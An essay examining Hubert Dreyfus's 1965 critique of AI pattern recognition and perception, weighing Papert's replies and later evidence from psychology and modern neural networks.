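Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory presented a more tolerant design, called Pandemonium, in 1958. Its lowest-level components each test for one feature. A higher-level component for each letter adds up the features that suggest that letter, weighting some more than others, and the program chooses the letter with the highest total. Suppose a pointed top counts 3 towards A, two uprights count 3 towards H, and a crossbar counts 2 towards both. A hastily written A without a crossbar still scores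 3 for A and 0 for H. The program can adjust the weights after a mistake.

Some researchers had already turned away from analysing letters into parts. In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, Bledsoe and Browning (1959) chose what they called "Gestalt recognition" of the whole letter. Their program picked random groups of points from across the grid and recorded which combinations each letter produced, without testing for any feature a person would name. But Gestalt psychologists would be unlikely to have accepted the label, because random groups of points do not reflect how a figure is organised.

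In 1960 Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that no program could yet produce test features of its own. Uhr and Vossler's *A Pattern-Recognition Program That Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts Its Own Operators* described one that could. The program turns each pattern into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each filled or empty. To make a feature detector, it copies a patch of 5 by 5 cells from a random place in a pattern and blanks out some of the cells, so that small distortions will not matter. It then slides the patch over the whole pattern and records how often and where it fits. The program keeps a list of these results for each letter and identifies a new pattern as the letter whose list is closest to the new pattern's results. It gives more weight to detectors that help produce right answers and replaces those that do not.

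After six passes through all 26 hand-printed capitals, a later version identified every example it had learned from and 96 percent of new examples by other people. In early tests with only five letters, 48 detectors designed by the programmers had identified 70 to 80 percent. The program did better than every human participant at learning to tell meaningless shapes apart. It was weaker on new cartoon drawings (70 percent) and new Arabic handwriting (55 percent), with ten patterns in each set.

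Dreyfus granted that this program partly solved the problem of finding features, but said its power was still uncertain because "it only recognizes five letters". *Computers and Thought*, an anthology he quotes elsewhere in the paper, included the program's result for all 26 letters. He repeated the mistake in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

Dreyfus complained more broadly that every program still worked through a list of traits. Minsky had criticised such lists himself. A program with a fixed list of properties copes badly with a scene containing several objects, because the list does not record which property belongs to which object. Minsky proposed describing the parts of a scene and the relations between them instead. Zobrist later argued in *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition* that programs needed perceptual grouping, and described a program for the board game Go that identified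 groups of stones. Dreyfus and his opponents therefore agreed on much of what was wrong with lists of traits, but disagreed about whether a digital computer could do better.

Machines that read print were the practical test. In 1957 Edwin Reifler, a translation researcher, expected that within about two years a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported estimates that a reliable and versatile print reader was five years away. By 1963 Oettinger expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, in the foreseeable future. Dreyfus remarked that the moon project was well under way while the print reader was still receding over the horizon. Oettinger's forecast was accurate. In November 1965, a month before RAND issued Dreyfus's paper, the US Post Office began using a machine in Detroit that sorted letters by reading the last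 line of typed addresses. Ray Kurzweil's reading machine, which handled many ordinary typefaces, followed in 1976.

### Distorted patterns and long lists of traits

Dreyfus described four increasingly difficult conditions under which people recognise patterns. In the easiest, the pattern is distorted, as when a letter is tilted, broken or surrounded by specks. He argued that people see the tilt at the same time as they recognise the letter, so they do not first straighten it and clean it up, as some programs did. They ignore the tilt and the specks as inessential, which he thought required insight.

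But a program that straightens a letter by turning it 20 degrees can also record the angle, so the fact that people see a letter's tilt is no evidence that they don't straighten it. Experiments on whether people do this have had mixed results. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) asked people whether two drawings showed the same solid object, and the answers took longer in direct proportion to the angle between the objects, as if people were mentally turning one of them. But Michael Corballis and colleagues (1978) found that people take very little longer to name a tilted letter than an upright one, so Dreyfus was probably right that people recognize the letters he had in mind without straightening them first.

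The next condition is that the relevant traits may be too numerous. Dreyfus thought that searching a branching list of them would soon become unmanageable as new patterns were added, because of the same exponential growth as in chess. Here that growth mostly helps the computer. Each yes-or-no question can halve the possibilities, as in Papert's search of an alphabetical list, so twenty questions are enough to pick out one pattern among a million. A program like Pandemonium with 1,000 traits and 1,000 patterns needs at most a million multiplications, and adding one more pattern adds only 1,000. The hard part is finding good traits. If traits matter only in combination, twenty of them have about a million combinations, too many for a designer who does not know which ones matter to test by hand. Even so, Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that mechanical recognition with a limited set of features "has gone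 about as far as it can go".

### Perceiving a thing and classifying it

Dreyfus also argued that people recognise an object without going through its traits at all. He took this from Gurwitsch, who distinguished perceiving an object of a certain kind from grasping it as an example of that kind. Someone who picks up a pencil to write a note sees a pencil, usually without thinking of it as a member of the class of pencils or noticing its length and point as reasons for calling it one. They can afterwards separate these traits from the object and attend to them, and the pencil then becomes an instance of a concept. Dreyfus concluded that a machine could recognise things only in this second, explicit way.

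Gurwitsch's description of the experience is convincing, but Dreyfus's conclusion depends on two meanings of "explicit". A trait may be explicit because a person is aware of it, or because some part of the system registers it separately. Uhr and Vossler cite David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that individual cells in a cat's visual system respond to particular patterns of light. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge at one angle and hardly at all to one at another angle. Nobody is aware of these cells at work, so a person may be unaware of any traits while the brain registers many of them.

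Dreyfus cited patients with brain injuries, whom Adhémar Gelb and Kurt Goldstein had studied in Germany, as evidence that recognising things by their traits is a poor substitute for seeing them as wholes. A "typical aphasic", he wrote, can recognise a triangle only by counting its sides and reasoning that, since a triangle has three sides, this must be one. Such patients, like a digital computer, have to use checklists, and they cannot cope with everyday life.

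Dreyfus does not name a patient, but his account resembles Gelb and Goldstein's most famous case, Schneider, a soldier wounded in the head by shell splinters in 1915. They reported that he could not see shapes and read by tracing the letters with small movements of his head and hand. If they stopped him from moving, he could not read. His condition was mainly what neurologists now call visual agnosia, a failure to recognise what one sees, rather than aphasia, a loss of language. He was also not typical, and in 1972 Dreyfus changed the "typical aphasic" to "some such aphasics".

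Neurologists who examined Schneider again in the 1940s found that he recognised shapes much better than the original reports implied. Georg Goldenberg (2003) suggested that Schneider had learned over years of examinations to behave as Gelb and Goldstein's theory predicted. There is better evidence that people can lose the perception of shape from David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's studies of a woman known as D.F. After carbon monoxide poisoning, she could not tell a square from an oblong by looking, or say how a slot was tilted, although she could post a card through it accurately.

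Even if Gelb and Goldstein's account is right, it does not favour Dreyfus over his opponents. A patient who slowly and deliberately counts the sides of a triangle may have lost a holistic way of seeing, but he may equally have lost a fast, unconscious process that used features and be replacing it with a slow, conscious one.

### Eyes, noses and smiles

In the next condition, the traits themselves depend on their context, as in Dreyfus's example of a face. The look of someone's eyes may depend so much on the rest of the face that nobody could recognise them through a slit. The eyes may bring out a curve in the nose that would go unnoticed in another face, and the nose may give a twist to the smile, which in turn affects the eyes. He argued that a program cannot list such traits separately because they do not exist separately.

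James Tanaka and Martha Farah (1993) later found good evidence that people perceive faces in something like this way. They taught people the names of several faces and then asked, for instance, which of two noses was Larry's. People answered more accurately when they saw the noses in Larry's face than when they saw them alone. This advantage disappeared for upside-down faces and for the doors and windows of houses, so it seems to depend on a special way of perceiving upright faces.

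In 1972 Dreyfus added a story from the Russian film director Vsevolod Pudovkin. Audiences saw the same shot of an actor's expressionless face after shots of a bowl of soup, a dead woman and a child at play, and thought he looked pensive, sad and happy in turn. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with noses, because the original film has not survived and when Stephen Prince and Wayne Hensley (1992) recreated the test, their viewers did not see the expression change.

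Papert thought a program could handle this kind of dependence by first guessing about the whole face. If it guesses that a man is pouting in one photograph and smiling in another, it can ignore how far his lips stick out when it compares the two. He also reported that people rely on particular features more than they realise, and that training them to look at specific features seems to improve their recognition, though he admitted he did not know the research well. Eyes, nose and smile influence one another in the same kind of circle Dreyfus found in words and their contexts, and a program can break it in the same ways.

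One program already used other figures to decide how to divide a drawing into parts. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric Analogy Problems* describes ANALOGY, a program by Evans that solves problems from intelligence tests. Given line drawings A, B and C, it has to choose the drawing that is related to C as B is to A. Suppose A is a triangle inside a circle and B is the same triangle beside the circle. The program describes each drawing as parts and relations between them, such as "X inside Y", and finds a rule that turns A into B, here "move the inner shape outside". If C is a square inside a diamond, the right answer is a square beside a diamond. A list of the shapes in B would not help to identify this answer, because the two drawings have no shapes in common.

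A drawing of overlapping shapes can be divided in several ways, so its parts are not given in advance. Papert points out that Evans's program has to decide how to divide complex figures and how to pair up their components. Evans published this work in 1964, so Papert could fairly object that Dreyfus had left it out. But the program works with clean line drawings, and finding the parts of a face is much harder.

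### Family resemblance and perspicuous grouping

In the hardest case, the things people group together may have no trait in common. Wittgenstein gave the example of games. Board games, ball games and solitaire overlap, but nobody can name a feature that all games share and that makes them games. He called this family resemblance, comparing it to a family in which some members share a nose, others a way of walking and others a temperament.

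Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) tested the idea. They chose twenty members from each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, and asked students to list each member's attributes. No category had more than one attribute that applied to all twenty members. The members that shared the most attributes with the others were also the ones people considered most typical.

A program that adds up evidence can recognize members of a group even if they have no trait common to all. Suppose four brothers have the traits ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. No trait belongs to all four, but a program that requires any three of the four traits accepts every brother. Pandemonium worked on this principle.

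Dreyfus also made a stronger claim: two members of a family need not have any exactly similar trait, and for any list of traits someone can invent a new member whose traits are like those on the list without being the same. Papert asked what "exactly similar" meant. If two brothers' big noses have to match exactly, even two views of the same man have nothing in common, and not even the crudest program requires that. If the noses only have to be roughly alike, a program can measure how alike they are. Uhr and Vossler's original program did this by scoring its results from 0 to 7 and choosing the letter with the smallest total difference, so a new example did not need to match an old one on any trait.

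Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a program that measures similarity also needs a way to decide which likenesses count. Dreyfus's answer is perspicuous grouping. To recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne, a person compares it with a typical Cézanne, if necessary by way of paintings that lie between the two. The viewer relies on cues from fringe consciousness that he could not list, and on insight into what makes the typical painting typical. He judges the new painting in relation to that one, not by a fixed definition, and so tolerates some ambiguity about where the group ends.

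By 1972 Dreyfus had added that people's purposes decide which traits matter. When manufacturers introduced a writing instrument with a ball at the end, people called it a ball-point pen, although it had no real point. He supposed they called it a pen because its mark, unlike a pencil's, could not be rubbed out. This is a better objection to a fixed list than the absence of common traits, because the right weights for "has a point" and "writes permanently" can change with people's purposes.

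### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Dreyfus used two drawings to argue that people process some information without making it explicit. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length have fins at their ends. The line with fins folded back over it, like a double-headed arrow, looks shorter than the line with fins spread outwards. Dreyfus wrote that the fins stay on the fringe of the perceptual field but affect how the lines look. A machine that scanned the lines point by point, he wrote, would "simply perceive the lines as equal, with no suspicion of illusion". He called this an example from gestalt psychology, though Franz Müller-Lyer published the illusion in 1889, before gestalt psychology existed.

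Papert called this Dreyfus's funniest example, because some real programs were already subject to an illusion in the same direction. He did not name the programs, but he explained how the illusion could arise. A line is more than the set of its points. To identify a line, a program also has to examine the space around it, and what it finds there can affect the result.

A digital program can misjudge the length of a line because of the fins at its ends, even if it does only exact arithmetic on separate points. Suppose it finds each end by averaging the positions of the dark points nearby. Counting inwards from the tip at 0, the last points of the line itself are at 0, 1 and 2. If two fins fold back over the line, they add two points at 1 and two at 2, and the average of all seven is about 1.3. If the fins spread outwards, the extra points are at −1 and −2, and the average is about −0.4. With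 the same error at both ends, the program would estimate the length of a 20-unit line as about 17.4 in the first case and 20.9 in the second. Dreyfus was right about a machine that measures only the line itself, but a digital machine doesn't have to work that way.

Papert conceded that the programs' illusion might have a different cause from the human one, since nobody had a satisfactory theory of the human illusion. Richard Gregory, in *Perceptual illusions and brain models*, thought such distortions could be important clues to how perception normally works, because they affect almost everyone in the same direction. He suspected that the fins on the lines act like the corners of a room or a building, so the visual system corrects the lines' apparent length for a distance that isn't there.

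### The Necker cube

The other drawing is the outline of a transparent cube, which the Swiss scientist Louis Albert Necker described in 1832. As a person keeps looking at it, the cube seems to face first one way and then the other. Dreyfus accepted that a machine could work out that the drawing fits a cube in either of two positions, but he denied that it could interpret the drawing first as one cube and then as the other. He argued that the machine would have to focus on some aspects and leave others in the background, but that for a machine "every point of the figure is equally explicit".

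Papert replied that a program by Adolfo Guzman, one of Minsky's students, could easily be adapted to do this. Guzman's program divides a line drawing into separate solid objects. It examines each corner and links regions that probably belong to the same object. A single corner can be misleading, so the program joins two regions only if they have at least two links. In an ordinary drawing of a solid cube, three faces meet at a central Y-shaped corner, which links each face to the other two. The outer end of each line between two faces is an arrow-shaped corner, which links those faces again. The program therefore joins the three faces into one object and keeps the background separate, since it has no links to them.

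Papert does not explain the adaptation, but there is a simple way to do it. The drawing of Necker's cube has two corners inside its outline, and three lines meet at each. Hiding the three lines at either corner leaves a solid cube, and the direction it faces depends on which corner is hidden. A program can hide each set of lines in turn, store the resulting description and act on it until it switches to the other. It then treats some lines as the visible front of an object and ignores others as hidden, which Dreyfus said no machine could do. But Dreyfus could not have known about Guzman's program, which came after his paper.

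Such a program would switch only on a schedule, and Papert's reply does not explain why people's perception switches by itself. In *An Information-Processing Explanation of Some Perceptual Phenomena* (1967), Simon argued that a process that attends to one part of a figure at a time and builds a description of it could account for such effects, which the gestaltists had attributed to the whole acting at once. On this account, the cube can reverse when attention moves to a different corner and the process builds a new description from there. Other psychologists have proposed that the brain cells supporting one reading tire until those supporting the other take over. Programmers can simulate either explanation, so the reversal alone does not show that perception is beyond a digital computer.

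Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) came closer to proving that a machine can be unable to recognize wholes. It studied devices that, like Pandemonium, add up evidence from separate tests. Minsky and Papert proved that such a device cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each test covers only a limited number of points, however many tests there are. An ordinary program can do this easily by following the line from one end. People cannot tell at a glance whether a tightly wound spiral is one line or two, and have to trace it as the program does.

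### What trained networks can do

Dreyfus moved between three claims about perception. The first is that people often recognise things without consciously checking their traits, and there is good evidence for this. The second is that programs in 1965 tested traits separately, which was broadly true, though Evans's program used relations. The third and boldest is that no digital machine could work any other way. Neural networks trained on photographs are now a much better test of this claim than the programs Papert had.

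A vision network starts with the brightness and colour of each point in a picture. Units in the first layer combine values from a small patch, and units in later layers combine those results over larger areas. As with AlphaZero, training determines which features the network uses. In 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, had the right answer among its five best guesses about 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the next best system.

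These networks did not at first recognize objects as people do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 96 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for a standard network called ResNet-50. A network could evidently identify most photographs from patches of fur or skin, making little use of the whole.

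But the reliance on texture came largely from training. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, the same kind of network classified pictures by shape 81 percent of the time. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported 87 percent for a much larger network trained on far more pictures. Priyank Jaini and colleagues (2023) classified pictures with Imagen, a program that generates pictures from text, and reported 99 percent.

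Networks also cope with the distortions in Dreyfus's first condition. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) tested networks and 90 people on pictures that were blurred, covered in noise, reduced to outlines or otherwise altered. The best networks were more accurate than people on most sets of altered pictures, but they still made different mistakes from people. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked people and networks whether the faces in each of twenty difficult pairs of photographs belonged to the same person. The best network did about as well as the best professional face examiners.

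Jake Snell and colleagues (2017) built something close to perspicuous grouping. Their network turns each picture into a list of numbers and averages the lists for a few examples of a new category to get a typical case. It then assigns a new picture to the category with the nearest typical case. Given five examples of each of five categories it had never seen, it was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The network learns which similarities matter from its earlier training, so nobody has to list them.

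Neural networks show gestalt effects, but unevenly. Been Kim and colleagues (2021) tested closure, the tendency to see fragments as parts of a complete figure. Inside a network trained on photographs, three aligned corners produced a response closer to that for a whole triangle than the same corners did when turned out of line. Networks without this training did not show the effect. Valerio Biscione and Jeffrey Bowers (2023) tested 16 networks on a wider range of grouping effects. They found human-like grouping only in the last stages of processing. Some networks showed it with simple dots, but there was much less of it with more complex shapes. In people, grouping is generally thought to begin early and to help with recognition, so networks may get similar results in a different way.

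Astrid Zeman and colleagues (2013) tested whether a model of the visual system would show the Müller-Lyer illusion. They trained it to judge which of two lines was longer, using figures in which the fins gave no consistent clue, until it was right more than 90 percent of the time. On the illusion figures, it made errors in the same direction as people. Its training included no photographs of rooms or buildings, so a machine can show the illusion without exposure to the corners that Gregory used to explain it.

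Models that also process text are harder to test. Tomer Ullman (2024) showed several of them pictures that looked like famous illusions but contained none, such as lines that actually differed in length. The models often described them as illusions anyway. They had apparently recognised the type of picture and repeated what people write about it, so a correct answer about the real illusion is little evidence of how such a model perceives it.

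Separating figure from ground is now an ordinary engineering task. Alexander Kirillov and colleagues (2023) trained a model, Segment Anything, on 11 million pictures with more than a billion outlined regions. When a user clicks on a point in a picture, the model separates the object there from its background. A click on a man's shirt could mean the shirt or the man, so the model can return three outlines with a score for each. Dreyfus had doubted that a digital machine's receptors could organise a scene into figure and ground without a stage of analogue processing. Segment Anything separates them on a digital computer, after a camera has turned the whole scene into numbers that record every point equally explicitly.

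## What Dreyfus said digital computers could not do

Dreyfus attributed the problems in work on chess, logic, translation and pattern recognition to one general limit. He held that digital computers lack fringe consciousness, insight and ambiguity tolerance, and that significant progress on tasks that need those abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

Dreyfus asked how far a digital computer could show the simple intelligence of children and some animals. He set aside the questions philosophers then liked to ask about robots, such as whether one could fall in love. A digital computer works in separate steps on symbols with a fixed number of possible values, such as 0 and 1. He did not rule out analogue computers, which represent quantities by something that varies continuously, such as a voltage.

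Dreyfus's confidence that the boundary is near varies within the paper. At the end of Part II, he writes that it "may be near". He opens Part III by promising to show that a boundary exists, near or far. In the conclusion, he says that current difficulties suggest it "is near". In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert separates three claims: that some limit exists in principle, that the field has stagnated, and that the limit lies just beyond what programs could already do. He points out that a limit would not affect research unless someone could say where it was.

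### The associationist assumption

The associationist assumption holds that all thinking consists of simple, determinate, separate operations. Dreyfus traced it from the Roman poet Lucretius through René Descartes and David Hume to nineteenth-century psychology. The assumption gave AI researchers a reason for optimism, because if people think in steps like a computer's, a programmer only has to find those steps. If people don't think this way, human intelligence is no evidence that a computer can be intelligent.

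In 1972 he replaced this assumption with four. The biological assumption is that the brain works like a set of digital switches, and the psychological assumption is that the mind follows formal rules. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can capture all intelligent behaviour, whether or not people follow them. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts that make sense on their own. The 1965 paper touches on several of these ideas but does not contain the list.

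Dreyfus first attacked the evidence that the brain works like a computer. In 1961 Newell and Simon postulated that a person solving a problem follows a program made up of elementary processes. Dreyfus accepted this as a working hypothesis, but he thought the mismatches between GPS and the student should have counted against it. Instead, in 1964 Newell and Simon reported "a growing body of evidence" that the brain's elementary processes closely resemble a computer's. Dreyfus could find no such evidence except the programs themselves. He argued that these counted as successes only for someone who already assumed that the mismatches were minor and that the student had silently performed the missing steps.

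The complaint is fair about the missing steps, but less fair about the programs as a whole. A program supports the hypothesis behind it if it predicts what people do and could have been wrong, and Newell and Simon published the places where theirs was wrong. Dreyfus likened their result, with its five exceptions, to a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. But scientists often keep a good theory despite exceptions. Astronomers kept Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and they found Neptune, which explained the deviation, but Mercury's deviation eventually required a new theory. In 1965 nobody could tell whether the exceptions to GPS could be explained within the existing theory or would require a new one.

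Dreyfus nevertheless called recent work in AI a crucial experiment that disconfirmed the assumption. A handful of small programs could not support that conclusion, because their failures showed only that the steps their programmers had chosen were not enough.

Dreyfus also attacked an argument that seemed to make experiments unnecessary. Feigenbaum had written in 1963 that human thinking consists of information processes in the nervous system, that these are "perfectly explicable", and that a digital computer, as a general information-processing device, can carry out any process explained in this way. Dreyfus replied that a computer is general only in the sense that it can process any information that someone has put into exact and complete form. Feigenbaum gave no reason to think that human thinking has such a form.

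Dreyfus quoted the neurophysiologist Theodore Bullock, who had written in 1958 that the junctions between nerve cells often add up incoming signals in a graded way before any cell fires. This undermines the argument that nerve cells are like switches because they either fire or don't. But a digital computer can also add graded quantities, to as many decimal places as the job requires.

### The ion solution

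Dreyfus then stated a better version of the argument himself. Because the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, equations can describe its physical processes, and a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve those equations and so simulate the brain. He accepted this in principle but denied that it supported the associationist assumption.

Dreyfus imagined a device that uses a solution of ions (electrically charged particles) to respond to the Müller-Lyer drawing as people do. The ions move until they reach equilibrium, and the state of the solution gives the answer. A digital computer could calculate the same result by breaking the equations into small steps, though it might take centuries. Dreyfus asked whether the solution must therefore be an ultra-rapid computer or use some secret heuristic. The answer to both is no, because the ions simply move to equilibrium.

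Suppose two connected water tanks of the same size are filled to depths of 10 and 4 centimetres. A program could calculate what happens by moving a quarter of the difference from the deeper tank to the shallower one at each step, giving depths of 8.5 and 5.5, then 7.75 and 6.25, and so on towards 7 and 7. The real water also settles at 7 and 7, but without any subtraction, and the size of the program's steps is the programmer's choice.

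This argument is sound, because being able to calculate what a process will do does not show that the process is itself a calculation. The argument removes a bad reason for thinking that people search unconsciously, but it is not evidence that they don't. Dreyfus himself cites Shannon's remark that the nervous system seems to mix digital and analogue methods.

### Simulating a device and processing its information

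A digital computer that could simulate the brain would seem capable of anything a human can do. Dreyfus answered that a computer solving the equations for the ion solution processes information about ions, whereas the solution itself processes information about lines. Similarly, a chess player who said his brain had reached a certain chemical equilibrium would be describing his physiology, not explaining how he noticed the Rook.

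The distinction holds for explanations but not for results. A simulated brain would be a poor theory of thinking, because a psychologist could not learn from chemical equations why the player noticed the Rook. But simulating a process can still produce its result. For example, an analogue circuit can add numbers by combining voltages, so that inputs of 2 and 3 volts give an output of 5. A program that simulates the circuit by calculating those voltages also adds 2 and 3, and anyone can read the sum from its output. A simulated chess player would likewise produce real chess moves.

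For researchers who cared only about results, the remaining objection was therefore practical. Dreyfus wrote that nobody knew the equations for the brain, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. But a useful simulation need not start from the brain's chemistry. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 nerve cells, using a map of its connections and a simple rule for when a cell fires. Their model correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. Artificial neural networks are much simpler still and do not copy any particular brain.

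### Endless facts

Besides the regress of planners and the circle of word meanings, Dreyfus argues in Part III that everyday life involves endless facts. His example is betting on horses. A program might do fairly well using each horse's age, jockey and past performance, perhaps better than the average handicapper. But other facts sometimes decide a race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner.

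Dreyfus argues that a machine that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, while one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Choosing extra facts at random would not help, because the machine would need a list to choose from, and nobody can write a complete one. He says people avoid the problem by keeping facts that might matter on the fringes of consciousness.

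Papert replied that people, too, sometimes fail where an intelligent person succeeds, since any bettor who is not "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective" will sometimes lose to another. He accused Dreyfus of using "intelligence" to mean never missing a relevant fact when proving that machines cannot have it, but to mean the intelligence people have when criticizing AI research.

Papert's reply defeats the dilemma as Dreyfus stated it. A program can also ignore a fact until someone reports it and then decide whether it matters, which avoids both examining everything and excluding things for good. Bettors do the same, since most never think about goldenrod. It is hard to recognize that unexpected news is relevant without having a rule for it, which was also the difficulty with Bar-Hillel's toy box. Programs of the 1960s could not do this, but current language models often can.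 If told that a horse is allergic to goldenrod and that the plant is flowering beside the track, they will point out the problem, although no programmer listed it.

William Benter (1994) described a computer-based statistical model that he had used to bet profitably on horse races in Hong Kong for five years. Like Dreyfus, he assumed that no program's list of facts would be complete, so he combined his model's estimates with the public's betting odds. If some bettors know about the jockey's fight, the odds may reflect it even though the program has no entry for fights.

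### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and made a forecast for each:

1. **Associationistic.** Meaning and context make no difference, and people learn by repetition. Examples are memorising nonsense syllables and the game of naming a country that begins with the last letter of the previous one. Computers can do these things.
2. **Non-formal.** Meaning and context matter but are not explicit, and people learn from examples. This area includes ordinary language, riddles and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns. He called it totally intractable for digital computers.
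3. **Simple-formal.** The rules are exact, and a machine can calculate far enough to do well. Examples are checkers, elementary logic and reading a typed page. He expected further progress.
4. **Complex-formal.** The rules are exact, but there are too many possibilities to work through, as in chess, Go and harder mathematics. He thought computers could manage this area only to a small extent.

Dreyfus thought researchers had succeeded with associationistic and simple-formal tasks and had wrongly expected the same methods to work on the rest. Newell, Shaw and Simon, for example, said they designed the Logic Theorist to find out how it is possible to prove theorems, discover scientific laws, play chess and understand English prose. In his scheme, these tasks have too little in common for researchers to learn much about all of them from one program.

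Dreyfus's classification explains well why early programs did well on some tasks and badly on others. But the boundary between simple-formal and complex-formal activities is weak. Dreyfus admits that the difference need not be absolute, and checkers and chess, his main example, differ in degree.

A computer does not have to search to play Nim, another of his simple-formal games. Players take turns removing matches from any one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows contain 3, 4 and 5 matches, which are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The winning method is to leave an even number of 1s in every column, which a player can do here by taking two matches from the row of 3 to leave 001, 100 and 101. Any reply makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make them all even again. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*,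 describe a computer called Nimrod that played this way, without looking ahead, at the 1951 Festival of Britain.

Dreyfus listed chess as an "uncomputable" game. Martin and Williams point out that this follows only if he had ruled out every practical method. He could reasonably dismiss a complete search, a shortcut like the one for nim, and rules of thumb taken from experts. But they argue that he missed a method that Deep Blue used. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had done well in them, so it could draw on human judgement that nobody had put into rules. He also missed the method of AlphaZero, which learned to play without any human games.

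Dreyfus also used the classification to answer Paul Armer, who had asked for a clearly defined task that only humans could do at the time but that machines might eventually accomplish. Dreyfus proposed the non-formal activities as a test and added that a machine able to do them could not be a digital computer.

### Pairing people with computers

Dreyfus recommended that, in the meantime, people and computers share the work in other fields as they might in chess. Once a person had found the structure of a problem, such as how to allocate jobs to machines in a workshop, a computer could calculate the details. Mechanical dictionaries would help translators. Computers could also recognise some complex patterns that people miss because other features stand out more. Bar-Hillel and Oettinger had made similar proposals.

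Dreyfus's division of labour, which left people to decide where to look, was good practical advice for 1965, but the best division depends on which partner is better at the task. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Dreyfus assumed that people would keep their advantage at deciding where to look, but in chess they lost it.

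### Had the field stagnated?

Dreyfus's claim that the boundary was near depended on his claim that progress had slowed. Papert first objected to the evidence, saying that Dreyfus had taken most of his programs from a 1963 anthology that reprinted some of the field's earliest work. This is largely true. Dreyfus's bibliography lists the anthology, *Computers and Thought*, and at least nine of its chapters, including the papers on the Logic Theorist, GPS, Samuel's checkers program and Gelernter's geometry program. A collection of classic papers would naturally show early success and little afterwards.

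Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. He argued that even if a program had failed because its task was too much for the machine, one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. He joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". The joke is slightly unfair, because Dreyfus does say that faster machines might extend what computers could do, though he never considers how much faster.

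How much a bigger computer helps depends on the method. In chess, a million times the capacity lets a program that examines every move look only about four moves further ahead, or eight with ideal pruning. Dreyfus was right that bigger machines would not solve the problem with that kind of search. Learning from examples benefits much more, because doubling the number of examples or connections roughly doubles the work of one pass through the training data. The IBM 7094, the machine Papert mentions, could do about 100,000 multiplications a second. A single chip now used to train neural networks can do around a thousand trillion simple operations a second, about ten billion times as many.

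Papert's third objection was that Dreyfus had mistaken specialised research for decline. Early aviation researchers built and flew whole aeroplanes, whereas later ones might study metals or mathematics and never build one. AI was changing in the same way, he said, so an outsider who looked only for more intelligent programs would miss most of the progress. Greenblatt, for example, had designed Mac Hack so that programmers could easily understand and change it, and had benefited from new tools for finding errors. Papert thought print readers were slow to arrive because a machine had to read more cheaply than a typist, while the moon project, to which Dreyfus had compared the work, had 10,000 times the budget.

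Specialised research can also fail to progress, so Papert's analogy does not prove that AI was advancing. Chess programs improved greatly within two years of Dreyfus's paper, but ALPAC found that machine translation had stalled. In 1973 James Lighthill, reviewing AI for Britain's Science Research Council, reported widespread disappointment and partly blamed the explosive growth in the number of possibilities that programs had to consider. Dreyfus had identified a real obstacle for programs that relied on search, but he had too little evidence to conclude that the whole field had stalled or that digital computers were the reason.

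### Papert's four barriers

Papert distinguished four kinds of barriers to research. A Turing Barrier is absolute, because it concerns things that no finite machine can do. For example, no program can determine, for every statement of standard logic, whether it is provable. Papert adds that people can't do this either. A Theory Barrier exists when researchers do not yet know how to do something. An Economic Barrier is a lack of money for enough programmers or memory, and a People Barrier is a shortage of talented researchers.

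In Papert's view, Dreyfus saw a Turing Barrier where there was none. Papert expected an intelligent robot to need a great deal of knowledge, so he thought the main obstacles were money and people. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez, educators sympathetic to Papert, apply his terms to later developments and argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking Theory Barriers for Turing Barriers. Face recognition once seemed as if it might be permanently beyond computers, but it became routine when researchers had better mathematical methods and more data.

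This is a fair criticism of Part III, where Dreyfus claims to have found a limit in principle. It is less fair to the rest of the paper, where he mostly argues that researchers were using the wrong method, which is closer to a Theory Barrier. Papert's forecast was only half right. He dismissed as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from "randomly connected, self-organizing" machines. Modern neural networks needed enormous amounts of money, as he had expected, but they start with random connections and organise themselves through training.

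### Neural networks as a test

Neural networks have refuted Dreyfus's claim about hardware. He thought no digital computer could do certain non-formal tasks, including translating ordinary language and recognising distorted patterns, and networks do both on digital chips. Schuering and Schmid write in *What Can Computers Do Now?* that recent advances have exceeded even optimistic forecasts. The refutation holds even though these chips do many calculations at once, because Dreyfus had said that a parallel set of discrete steps would not be enough either.

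A defender of Dreyfus could say that the computer only simulates the network and that the network does the recognising. This defence uses Dreyfus's own distinction between simulating a device and processing its information. But he had conceded that such simulation was possible in principle and dismissed it as impossible in practice. It later became practical, so even on this defence he was wrong about what digital computers would do.

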